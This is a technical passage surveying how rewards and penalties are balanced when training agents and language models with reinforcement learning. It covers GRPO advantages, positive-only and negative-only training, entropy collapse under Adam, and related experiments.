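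MacGlashan and colleagues tested this idea by showing people agents with good, average or bad policies. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), they report that the agent's current policy influenced the feedback people gave. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage. Praise makes an action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. The agent doesn't plan to collect future praise, so it has no incentive to circle. COACH converges to a local optimum with this kind of feedback, and people used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learned from the raw images of the game Minecraft.

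However, human feedback doesn't exactly match the advantage. When an agent always takes the same correct step, that step's advantage is zero because it is no better than what the agent usually does. Yet Ho and colleagues' participants were still praising such steps after a week of perfect performance. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could learn suboptimal behaviour from three types of feedback: ordinary rewards, advantages, and judgements of whether an action matches the desired policy. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each type.

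## Language models trained only on right or only on wrong answers

For some tasks, a program can score a model's answers, for example by comparing a maths result with the known answer or running code on test cases. Researchers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and it has become a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models. Because the program marks each answer as right or wrong, experimenters can study what a model learns from its right answers separately from what it learns from its wrong ones.

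A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to these probabilities. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The checker scores only the finished answer, so every token receives the same score. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, training also penalises the correct steps before it.

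### Eight answers to the same problem

GRPO, a popular training method, has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage is then 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for a right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so the advantages are 1.5 / 0.866 = 1.73 and −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58. Penalising wrong answers therefore has the same effect as not rewarding them.

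Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, give the general formula. If a share p of the answers is right, the advantages are

√((1 − p) / p) for a right answer and −√(p / (1 − p)) for a wrong one.

If only one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The positive and negative advantages cancel out in any mixed group, so right and wrong answers have equal weight overall. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, like the policy-gradient agent that never found its goal.

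A designer who wants penalties to count for more or less therefore has to change the weights after this calculation, or skip it. The most extreme choice is to train only on right answers or only on wrong ones.

### Training on half of the answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* tested positive-only and negative-only training on two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The models trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, and in each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. Positive-only training discarded the wrong answers and gave the right ones a reward of +1, while negative-only training discarded the right answers and gave the wrong ones −1. The researchers switched off the normalisation for both, because the remaining rewards were all equal and normalising them would have made every advantage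 zero.

They measured the results with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 depends more on how varied its attempts are. For example, suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, and a second model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the second has a pass@8 of over 99%.

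The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of problems from American school competitions.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
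| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, negative-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO, even though the model was never rewarded for a right answer. Its pass@256 did not change. Positive-only training also improved pass@1, but the model's answers became so much less varied that it fell behind the original model with only four attempts per problem. The differences in pass@256 on AIME are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, and the worst and best results differ by just four problems (13 and 17 solved).

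Entropy on the test problems stayed close to the original model's with negative-only training but fell quickly with positive-only training. PPO and GRPO were in between. The positive-only model soon had the largest share of training problems with all eight answers right, but its accuracy on new problems rose fast and then levelled off.

The results were more surprising for Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that reasons at length and gets 94.5% of MATH problems right on the first attempt. The researchers trained the model with this mode turned off, leaving that ability unused. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 to 94.0 and GRPO to 93.9. Positive-only training brought no improvement and made the model clearly worse on MATH and AMC23, presumably because it reinforced the shorter answers the model was already giving.

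With negative-only training, however, performance declined after hundreds of updates. The variant in the last row of the table, which gives right answers +0.1 and wrong ones −1, avoided this decline and had the best or joint best result on MATH for every k up to 64. Its rewards outweigh its penalties only when more than ten out of eleven answers are right, so until then the model still learns mainly from its mistakes.

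### Where the probability goes

How can a model improve if training only shows it what is wrong? The answer lies in how it calculates its probabilities. The network gives each token v a score z, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens).

Suppose the model has picked token y and receives a reward R of +1 or −1. To find the update, one differentiates π(y) with respect to each logit and multiplies by R. The logit of y changes in proportion to

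R · π(y) · (1 − π(y)),

and the logit of every other token v in proportion to

−R · π(y) · π(v).

If a model chooses among only three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a penalty for A changes their logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The next table compares this with other updates of the same size.

| Update | A | B | C | Entropy |
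|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalise A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Reward B | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Reward A | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Penalise C | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Penalising A and rewarding B both raise B's probability to 0.38, but the penalty raises C's logit while the reward lowers it, and this difference adds up over many updates. If small penalties for A continue until B reaches 0.80, A and C both end up at 0.10. If rewards for B bring it to 0.80, A ends up at 0.15 and C at 0.05. If C is the start of another correct solution, positive-only training has made that solution half as likely even though the model never tried it.

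The penalty gives B three times as large an increase as C because B was three times as likely. For these probabilities, an entropy bonus would instead change the logits in proportion to −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, so C gains more than B just because it was less likely. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of the unlikely tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus promotes them along with the useful ones.

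The factor 1 − π(y) also protects tokens that already have a high probability. Wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar and correct arithmetic, but a penalty for a token with a probability of 0.99 lowers its logit by only about 0.01. Penalties for a mistake also stop once the model no longer makes it.

These effects depend on the probabilities the model already assigns to each token. A penalty for A is useful if B or C is right. If the right token is a fourth one with a probability of 0.001, the penalty raises its logit by only 0.0006, and nearly all the probability taken from A goes to B and C, which are also wrong. Training then has to penalise B and C as well before the right token becomes likely. A reward for the fourth token would raise its probability directly, but the model first has to produce it, which happens on average once in a thousand attempts.

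### Two conditions with the same average update

Training only on right answers and training only on wrong ones have the same aim, because a model that gives more right answers must give fewer wrong ones. The two can also change the model's logits by the same amount on average. Suppose a model gives complete answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only A is wrong. The software in these experiments divides each change by the old probability of the sampled answer, so a penalty for A changes the three logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Negative-only training applies this penalty 60% of the time, which gives an average change of −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Positive-only training rewards B 30% of the time and C 10% of the time. A reward for B changes the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and a reward for C changes them by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. The average change is again −0.24, +0.18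 and +0.06.

Rewards and penalties have different effects because training uses only a small sample of the possible answers. If the software could average over all of them, and used the same step size for both, the choice would hardly matter. Suppose a model has two right answers to a problem, each with a probability of 0.5, and so never gives a wrong one. Negative-only training doesn't change this model, and GRPO doesn't either, since every advantage is zero. Positive-only training rewards whichever answer the model gives. A single reward with a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, so the model is likely to give the same answer next time and be rewarded again. With many samples and small steps this happens more slowly, but the model can still end up giving only one of the two answers, although neither was better.

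By the later stages of positive-only training, most of the model's answers to MATH problems are right. The training keeps updating the model even though there is little left to correct, which probably explains much of the loss of entropy.

### Problems the model can't yet solve

The same reasoning suggests that penalties alone are inefficient when right answers are rare. If 1% of answers are right, negative-only training adds up 99 penalties for every reward that positive-only training would use, but both have the same average effect. If each answer adds a similar amount of random noise, the negative-only update is about ten times (√99) as noisy.

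In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of training on problems that were familiar and unfamiliar to the model, using Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they also trained with both right and wrong answers using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that leaves out groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles.

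| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Both kinds of answer | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Positive-only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Negative-only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

In maths, the model could learn from its right answers alone or its wrong answers alone. On the logic puzzles, training only on wrong answers produced no improvement, while training only on right answers produced more than half the improvement gained from using both. Penalties kept entropy high on these puzzles too, but the model's varied attempts were still wrong. High entropy therefore helps only if some of the alternatives are worth trying.

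Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model already has strong abilities in a subject, which they measure with pass@k. Their own results don't fit this perfectly, because they classify Llama as weak in maths, yet negative-only training helped it slightly more than positive-only training on MATH500. A simpler explanation may be that negative-only training works when the model is fairly likely to produce a good alternative to its wrong answer. This was often true on MATH500, where Llama already solved about a third of the problems, but hardly ever on SynLogic.

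*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested whether the earlier results held across three models with different backgrounds, again comparing training on only right or only wrong answers with DAPO. Training lasted 300 steps on a larger set of maths problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the original experiment, improved with either kind of answer alone, and it improved more with both. Even for this model, training on only wrong answers did no better than DAPO on pass@32, so it didn't let the model solve a wider range of problems than DAPO did.

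DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by copying a stronger model's solutions, got worse when trained on only right answers or only wrong answers. It improved steadily only when trained on both.

Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without such preparation, failed under both kinds of training. With positive-only training, its answers shrank until it gave only a final answer with no working. Some of these guesses were right and earned a reward. Its training score fell sharply, then partly recovered. With negative-only training, the score went up and down without lasting progress, and some answers turned into strings of garbled characters. The researchers explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. This would be expected if one plausible continuation after another led to a wrong answer and was penalised, because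 eventually only implausible ones would be left.

On the DeepSeek model, positive-only training made answers shorter and negative-only training made them longer. Negative-only training also scored lower on the training problems but did better on new ones. The researchers also counted short word sequences in the answers. Positive-only training produced the most sequences that had already appeared in earlier right answers, while negative-only training produced the most that had never appeared before.

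### How much weight to give to mistakes

Extra weight on mistakes may still be useful despite the failures of negative-only training. In the same set of experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after multiplying the advantages of either the right or the wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the others unchanged. More weight on right answers made the training score rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened the answers. More weight on wrong answers kept the model's output more varied but slowed its progress.

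Only the ratio of the two weights seemed to matter. Doubling the weight of right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones. This is plausible because the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of each update to the recent size of the gradients, so doubling both weights changes little.

A ratio of 0.5, which gives wrong answers twice the weight of right ones, worked best on new problems. It is hard to compare directly with the ratio of 0.1 in the earlier experiment. Group-relative advantages give successes and failures equal totals before weighting, so a ratio of 0.5 always makes the total penalty twice the total reward. With the earlier experiment's fixed rewards of +0.1 and −1, the balance depends on how often the model is right. The rewards add up to 3% of the penalties when a quarter of the answers are right, 30% when three-quarters are, and 50% when five out of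 six are. The two settings may therefore have been fairly similar late in training.

The +0.1 variant also performed more consistently across models than negative-only training. Its average score on five tests of maths, science and programming was higher than DAPO's on all three models, though only by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same tests, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

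*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the complete update with the parts that come from positive and negative advantages. The two parts were roughly similar in size, but the negative part was closer in direction to the complete update, at an average angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5° for the positive part. This suggests that penalties largely determine the direction of ordinary training, but it doesn't show that more penalties would improve the model.

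### Why penalties don't stop the search

In MysteryPath, a penalty of less than 0.01 for each fall was enough to stop the agents from searching, but language models can receive a penalty of 1 for every wrong answer and still try new solutions. One reason is that the model has to write something, and unless the scoring lets it decline to answer, it can avoid the penalty only by being right. An empty or evasive response receives the same penalty as a failed attempt. In this respect the penalty is closer to one given at every step, which made Q-learning agents switch from actions they had tried to ones they hadn't.

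The other reason concerns which tokens are penalised. In the table of updates above, penalising A raised the entropy and penalising C lowered it. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that at every point in an answer there is a threshold probability above which penalising a token raises entropy and rewarding it lowers entropy. Below the threshold, the effects are reversed. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.50. B is below it, so rewarding B also raised the entropy.

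A model mostly writes tokens to which it already assigns a high probability, so rewarding right answers mostly makes those tokens even more likely. Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the model picks rare tokens less often as its probabilities become more concentrated, which leaves fewer chances to reward a rare token and restore some variety.

They also prove that if the model received the same reward or penalty for every token it might write, the effects on entropy would cancel out on average. Whether penalties preserve exploration therefore depends on which tokens appear in the wrong answers and on not training on the right answers, not just on the penalties being negative.

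Experiments with three models confirmed the pattern. The researchers changed the weight of the most likely or least likely fifth of the tokens, separately for right and wrong answers. Entropy rose when they gave more weight to likely tokens in wrong answers or unlikely tokens in right ones, and fell in the other two cases.

They then built a training method on this result. It doubles the weight of the two kinds of token that raise entropy, then phases out the extra weight over 200 steps, because keeping it too long made training unstable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score over the five tests was 48.7%, compared with 44.1% for DAPO and 45.3% for the +0.1 variant. Its score in maths alone was 53.2%. Removing the extra weight from either the rewards for unusual successes or the penalties for confident mistakes lowered the maths score equally, to 50.8%, and removing both lowered it to 48.3%.

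Penalizing a wrong answer can also make useful steps less likely, because right and wrong answers to the same problem often begin with the same steps.

 

To avoid this, *ResRL* (2026) compares the model's internal representations of right and wrong answers and penalises only the part of a wrong answer that doesn't overlap with the right ones.

Gu and colleagues found that a simpler adjustment also helps. They compared a fixed penalty of 1 with the group-relative penalty, which is smaller on problems the model mostly gets wrong and larger on those it mostly gets right. Right answers earned +1 in both cases. With the group-relative penalty, each update made the right answers more likely, and accuracy was higher even though entropy was lower. Evidently, not all the variety that the fixed penalty preserved was useful. An ordinary entropy bonus raised entropy but hardly changed how many problems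 the model failed on every attempt.

### Checkers that can only find mistakes

Negative-only training is more clearly useful when a checker identifies wrong answers more reliably than right ones. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong in one collection of programming problems, and 65% in another. When the model looked for errors in its own solutions to olympiad problems, 96% of those it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted. Rewarding every accepted answer would therefore reinforce many mistakes.

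Xu and colleagues' method penalises rejected answers and gives no reward to accepted ones. It scales the penalties by the share of answers accepted, so they have a quarter of their full weight if two of eight answers pass and no weight if none do. Xu and colleagues argue that when every answer has failed, nothing indicates which answers should become more likely instead, and the model may move on to new kinds of failure. The penalty for an answer also fades once that answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model. Both precautions address the drift towards nonsense that Qwen3-8B-Base showed.

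The method raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 across five sets of problems from 46.9% to 52.9%. GRPO, which treated every accepted answer as right, reached 48.9%, and the +0.1 variant 50.7%. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were similar, except that GRPO did slightly better than the method on the olympiad problems.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, make the opposite choice about groups in which every answer is wrong. These groups come from the hardest problems, and under GRPO a model learns nothing from them until it happens to produce a right answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. Compared with wrong answers to problems that the model didn't soon solve, wrong answers to problems that it did had more of their uncertainty near the beginning, where the model was still choosing an approach.

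Their method therefore gives larger penalties to wrong answers with an uncertain beginning. These answers are the most promising, but a penalty has more effect where the model still has plausible alternatives. Where the model is nearly certain, the factor 1 − π(y) makes the update small. The method raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about three and two more problems out of 30. Zhu and colleagues used a checker with the right answers and a model trained extensively in maths, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the warning about groups in which every answer has failed. Penalties can help without any successful example if the model still has good alternatives, and uncertainty at the start of an answer may be a sign that it does.

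## When penalties outweigh rewards in language-model training

Training with only penalties turned some of Qwen3-8B-Base's answers into garbled characters. Ordinary training, which uses both rewards and penalties, can end the same way if the penalties outweigh the rewards for long enough. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of collapse in search agents, which are language models that answer a question by querying a search engine, reading the results and searching again if necessary.

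### Search agents that stopped making sense

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train three small models on questions that usually take several searches to answer. Each model made five attempts at each question and could search a copy of Wikipedia up to four times per attempt. The reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how many words the answer shared with the correct one.

All three models collapsed, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after 40 of 205 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B after 58 of 205, and Qwen2.5-3B after 292 of 410. Their reasoning first turned into a mixture of word fragments, computer code and symbols from several alphabets. Later it was mostly the same token repeated. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

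Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the attempts at a question, but every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the negative total can be larger if failed attempts contain more text or more searches than successful ones.

Wu and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the collapse. Many failed attempts were written in good English and were wrong only in their conclusions. Training kept making the model less likely to produce such text, and there were too few rewards to keep its language sensible.

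The timing alone is weak evidence because many things change during training, but they also varied the balance directly in Qwen2.5-3B. Equal totals of reward and penalty gave the best results. With more weight on rewards, training was stable, but the agent explored less and reached a lower maximum. With less weight on rewards, the agent's language deteriorated and it eventually collapsed.

### Smaller penalties for useful searches

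Penalising a wrong final answer also penalises any useful searches that came before it. To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues checked whether successful attempts at the same question had found the same documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the penalised searches had returned only documents that a successful attempt had also found. They read 100 such searches and judged 89 helpful.

One remedy, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty for a search in proportion to the share of its documents that also appear in successful attempts. If two of its three documents do, the search receives a third of the usual penalty. Repeated searches get no reduction, so the agent can't avoid penalties by sending the same query again.

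For the final answer, CalibAdv scales up the rewards until they equal the penalties in each group. It also supplies the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The model previously wrote this marker itself at the start of every attempt, so training constantly rewarded and penalised it, and its probability fluctuated.

The table shows the results as Wu and colleagues added these changes to Qwen2.5-7B one by one. The score measures word overlap with the correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions. An output counts as nonsense if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, exceeds 50.

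| Training | Score | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.15 | collapsed |
| With the opening marker supplied | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| With smaller penalties for useful searches as well | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| With balanced final answers as well | 56.70 | 0.00% |

Balancing the final answers hardly changed the score but removed the remaining nonsense. The score for ordinary GRPO comes from the last model saved before the collapse, so part of the improvement reflects longer training. Knowing which searches were useful helped somewhat. When Wu and colleagues instead halved the penalty for every search, the score was 55.1.

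None of the three models collapsed with CalibAdv, and their scores rose by an average of 11.8% relative to ordinary GRPO.

### How Adam magnifies tiny side effects

Penalising a token shifts probability to other tokens, but the penalty doesn't specify which ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, explains why much of that probability can end up on tokens the model never uses.

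A model's vocabulary contains more than 100,000 tokens, and most of them don't occur in a given batch of answers. Their logits still change, because each reward for another token lowers them slightly and each penalty raises them slightly. For an absent token j, the total change is proportional to

−m · π(j),

where π(j) is its probability and m is the sum of all the advantages in the batch. If rewards and penalties balance, m is zero and the side effects cancel. If penalties outweigh rewards, m is negative and every absent token becomes a little more likely.

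This would hardly matter with plain gradient descent. A token with a probability of one in a million would get a thousandth of the push that a token with a probability of one in a thousand gets, and both pushes would be small. But language models usually learn with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A parameter whose gradients are tiny but always point the same way then moves about as far as one with large gradients, so both tokens rise by about the same amount.

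These small steps can add up. Suppose the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.01% at each position, so that about one in ten answers of 1,000 tokens contains one. If training raises their logits by 5, their probabilities grow almost 150-fold, and an answer of that length contains about 15 of them.

The effect also explains why the balance between rewards and penalties matters. As the previous section showed, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would change the logits in the same direction if training could average over all possible answers. Decugis and colleagues therefore conclude that the difference in entropy must come from the optimiser.

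Suppose a rare token appears in only one batch out of 100, in a wrong answer. With plain gradient descent, the one large push down from that batch can cancel the 99 small pushes up from the others. If every push becomes a step of equal size, the token ends up 98 steps higher.

The proof by Decugis and colleagues covers only a simplified version of Adam that uses the sign of each gradient but not its size. Real Adam averages over many batches and adds a small constant to the divisor, so it doesn't fully magnify the smallest gradients. They found the same effect in simulations with more realistic settings, but their result predicts the direction of the change in entropy, not its size.

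Researchers also looked for the effect in trained models. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token. In runs where rewards and penalties were unbalanced, the main change to this layer moved more than 99.9% of the tokens the same way, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic tokens in a model trained on programming. This measurement doesn't show whether the tokens became more or less likely, but the theory predicts that they became more likely when penalties dominated.

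One garbled output that Wu and colleagues report mixes English and code with Chinese, Korean, Russian and Arabic characters. They also used AdamW, so the same effect may have contributed to their search agents' collapse.

### Changing the balance

To vary only the balance between rewards and penalties, Decugis and colleagues started from Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They then divided every negative advantage by a number δ. If two of eight answers are right, the advantages are 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the rewards and penalties each total 1.5. Setting δ to 0.5 doubles the penalties to 3, and setting it to 2 halves them to 0.75.

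Values of δ above 1 made entropy collapse. Decugis and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of right answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as strongly correlated as those of wrong answers. Rewards therefore push the model repeatedly in similar directions, while penalties push it in more varied ones, which stops it from settling on a few solutions.

Values of δ below 1 raised entropy, but the change to the last layer became increasingly concentrated in a single direction. That direction shifted almost the entire vocabulary in the same way regardless of the question, so the change contained little information about what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

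In a 7-billion-parameter model with δ = 0.3, about 97% of the total change to the weights was in the last layer, compared with less than 10% under balanced training. The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model with δ = 0.8, where the last layer accounted for 4% of the change, compared with 0.7% under balanced training.

Decugis and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 3.3 or 2 for the smaller model (δ = 0.3 or 0.5) and by 1.25 for the larger one (δ = 0.8). They argue that a small model's right answers rely on a few brittle patterns, so it needs more protection against repeating them. In general, they advise starting with equal weights and increasing the penalties only if entropy collapses.

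The test results for the smaller model are mixed. The table compares the percentage of problems solved after balanced training and after training with doubled penalties. Both models trained on programming problems, so the AIME problems also test how well their abilities transfer to mathematics.

| Test | Balanced, 1 attempt | Doubled penalties, 1 attempt | Balanced, 100 attempts | Doubled penalties, 100 attempts |
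|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Doubling the penalties improved three of the four results for a single attempt but lowered all four for 100 attempts. If penalties mainly preserved variety, as they seemed to in the original experiment with negative-only training, doubling them should have helped with many attempts. But most of the differences are small, and the model had first learned to reason by training on another model's solutions, which may have changed the effect of the penalties.

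Across the training methods that Decugis and colleagues compared, models with higher entropy tended to give less diverse answers. This is possible because occasionally inserting an odd word raises a model's entropy without giving it another way to solve the problem.

FADE, the paper's own method, increases the penalties only while entropy is below a target. It also focuses on problems about as hard as the model can currently handle. On LiveCodeBench v6, it raised the smaller model's score from 37.4% to 40.7% with one attempt per problem and from 62.5% to 68.2% with 100. A method that kept rewards and penalties balanced and only gave more weight to harder problems reached 40.3% and 66.0%, so the choice of problems probably contributed more than the adjustable penalties.

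The FADE results also cast doubt on how harmful the concentrated updates are. In the run with the highest entropy target, 91% of the change to the last layer eventually lay in a single direction, yet this run had the best single-attempt result on AIME 2025, at 31.3%.

### Two identical runs with different endings

A model can also train well for a long time when penalties dominate, and then fail. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiplied or divided the positive advantages in GRPO by ten and left the negative ones unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem.

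Multiplying the rewards by ten made entropy fall fastest and gave poor results when the model had many attempts at each problem. Dividing them by ten worked better than ordinary GRPO, raising the share of MATH problems solved from 76.5% to 77.2% with one attempt and from 90.3% to 92.8% with 16.

But in repeat runs with the same settings, one run stayed fairly stable and another collapsed after about step 78. The number of problems with all eight answers wrong swung up and down and eventually rose above 110. A good result from a single run is therefore weak evidence that weighting penalties heavily is safe.

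Yu and colleagues suggest that penalties can strengthen some wrong answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right and the advantages of those two have been divided by ten. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.17 and each wrong one −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to −3.12. The logit of a wrong answer that appears once falls by 0.58 directly, but every answer's logit also rises by 3.12 times that answer's probability. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 gains 0.94 this way, so its logit rises by 0.36 overall despite the penalty.

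This calculation assumes that all eight sampled answers are different. An answer with a probability of 0.3 would appear 2.4 times on average, and its logit would then lose 1.39 directly and gain 0.94. The logit therefore falls on average, and rises only when the answer is sampled less often than expected. The explanation may account for some bad updates, and for why a run's failure depends on luck, but it doesn't show that penalties systematically favour wrong answers.

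Yu and colleagues address this by starting with small rewards and increasing them as the model improves. In mathematics, they multiply each positive advantage by the fraction of answers in the batch that are right, so the factor is 0.3 when 30% are right. On its own, this change raised GRPO's results on MATH from 76.5% to 77.6% with one attempt and from 95.0% to 97.0% with 256 attempts.

### Questions without a single right answer

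Medical advice and other open-ended answers can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. Zeng, Li and colleagues (*EAPO*, 2026) tested the balance between rewards and penalties on two sets of Chinese medical questions, RJUA (urology) and CMD (a range of specialties).

The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote four answers to each question. Each answer received a score that combined its format, word overlap with a reference answer, relevance as rated by a second model, and reasoning as rated by another language model. Answers that scored at least the average for their question counted as positive, and the rest as negative. A good answer could therefore receive a penalty because the other three were better.

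Zeng and colleagues fixed the weight on either positive or negative answers at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5. More weight on negative answers produced higher entropy and longer responses, while more weight on positive answers had the opposite effect. A negative weight of 5 led to the highest reward during training, but the reward fluctuated strongly towards the end.

The table shows some of the test results. The weights are given with the positive side first.

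| Weights | RJUA, overlap | RJUA, relevance | CMD, overlap | CMD, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 | 0.173 | 0.752 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 | 0.170 | 0.763 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 | 0.184 | 0.787 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 0.187 | 0.793 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 | 0.186 | 0.754 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 | 0.185 | 0.808 |
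| 0 and 1 | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.194 | 0.792 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that penalties should be weighted about five times as heavily as rewards, because both settings with this ratio did best on RJUA. On CMD, however, negative-only training had the highest overlap, and a ratio of ten to one had the highest relevance.

The results also vary for reasons largely unrelated to the balance. Weights of 5 and 1 have the same ratio as weights of 1 and 0.2, so they should give similar results with an Adam-type optimiser. But their overlap scores on RJUA differ by 0.028, almost as much as the 0.034 gained by multiplying the penalties by five. The table is fairly good evidence that too much weight on rewards is harmful on these measures, but it can't establish an exact ratio.

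The choice of measure matters too. When a language model judged the quality of the answers on CMD, positive-only training scored 0.783, ordinary GRPO 0.649 and negative-only training 0.544. These scores reflected medical accuracy and safety, which word overlap can easily miss, since an answer that recommends the wrong drug may share most of its words with the correct one. Zeng and colleagues did not include the judge's scores in their comparison of weights, so the best balance for actual medical advice could be quite different.

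EAPO, like FADE, adjusts the balance between rewards and penalties according to entropy. It multiplies the weight of positive answers, initially 0.2, by the ratio of current to starting entropy, so the weight falls to 0.1 when entropy has halved. On RJUA, EAPO's average score of 0.664 was only slightly above those of negative-only training (0.662) and GRPO (0.655), but its entropy and response length were more stable.

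These automatic methods can adjust the balance in opposite directions late in training. As a model learns, its accuracy normally rises and its entropy falls. Yu and colleagues' method gives rewards more weight as accuracy rises, whereas EAPO gives them less as entropy falls. Both did at least slightly better than GRPO, but on different tasks, so it is still unclear which signal a designer should follow.

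### Penalties for answers the model no longer gives

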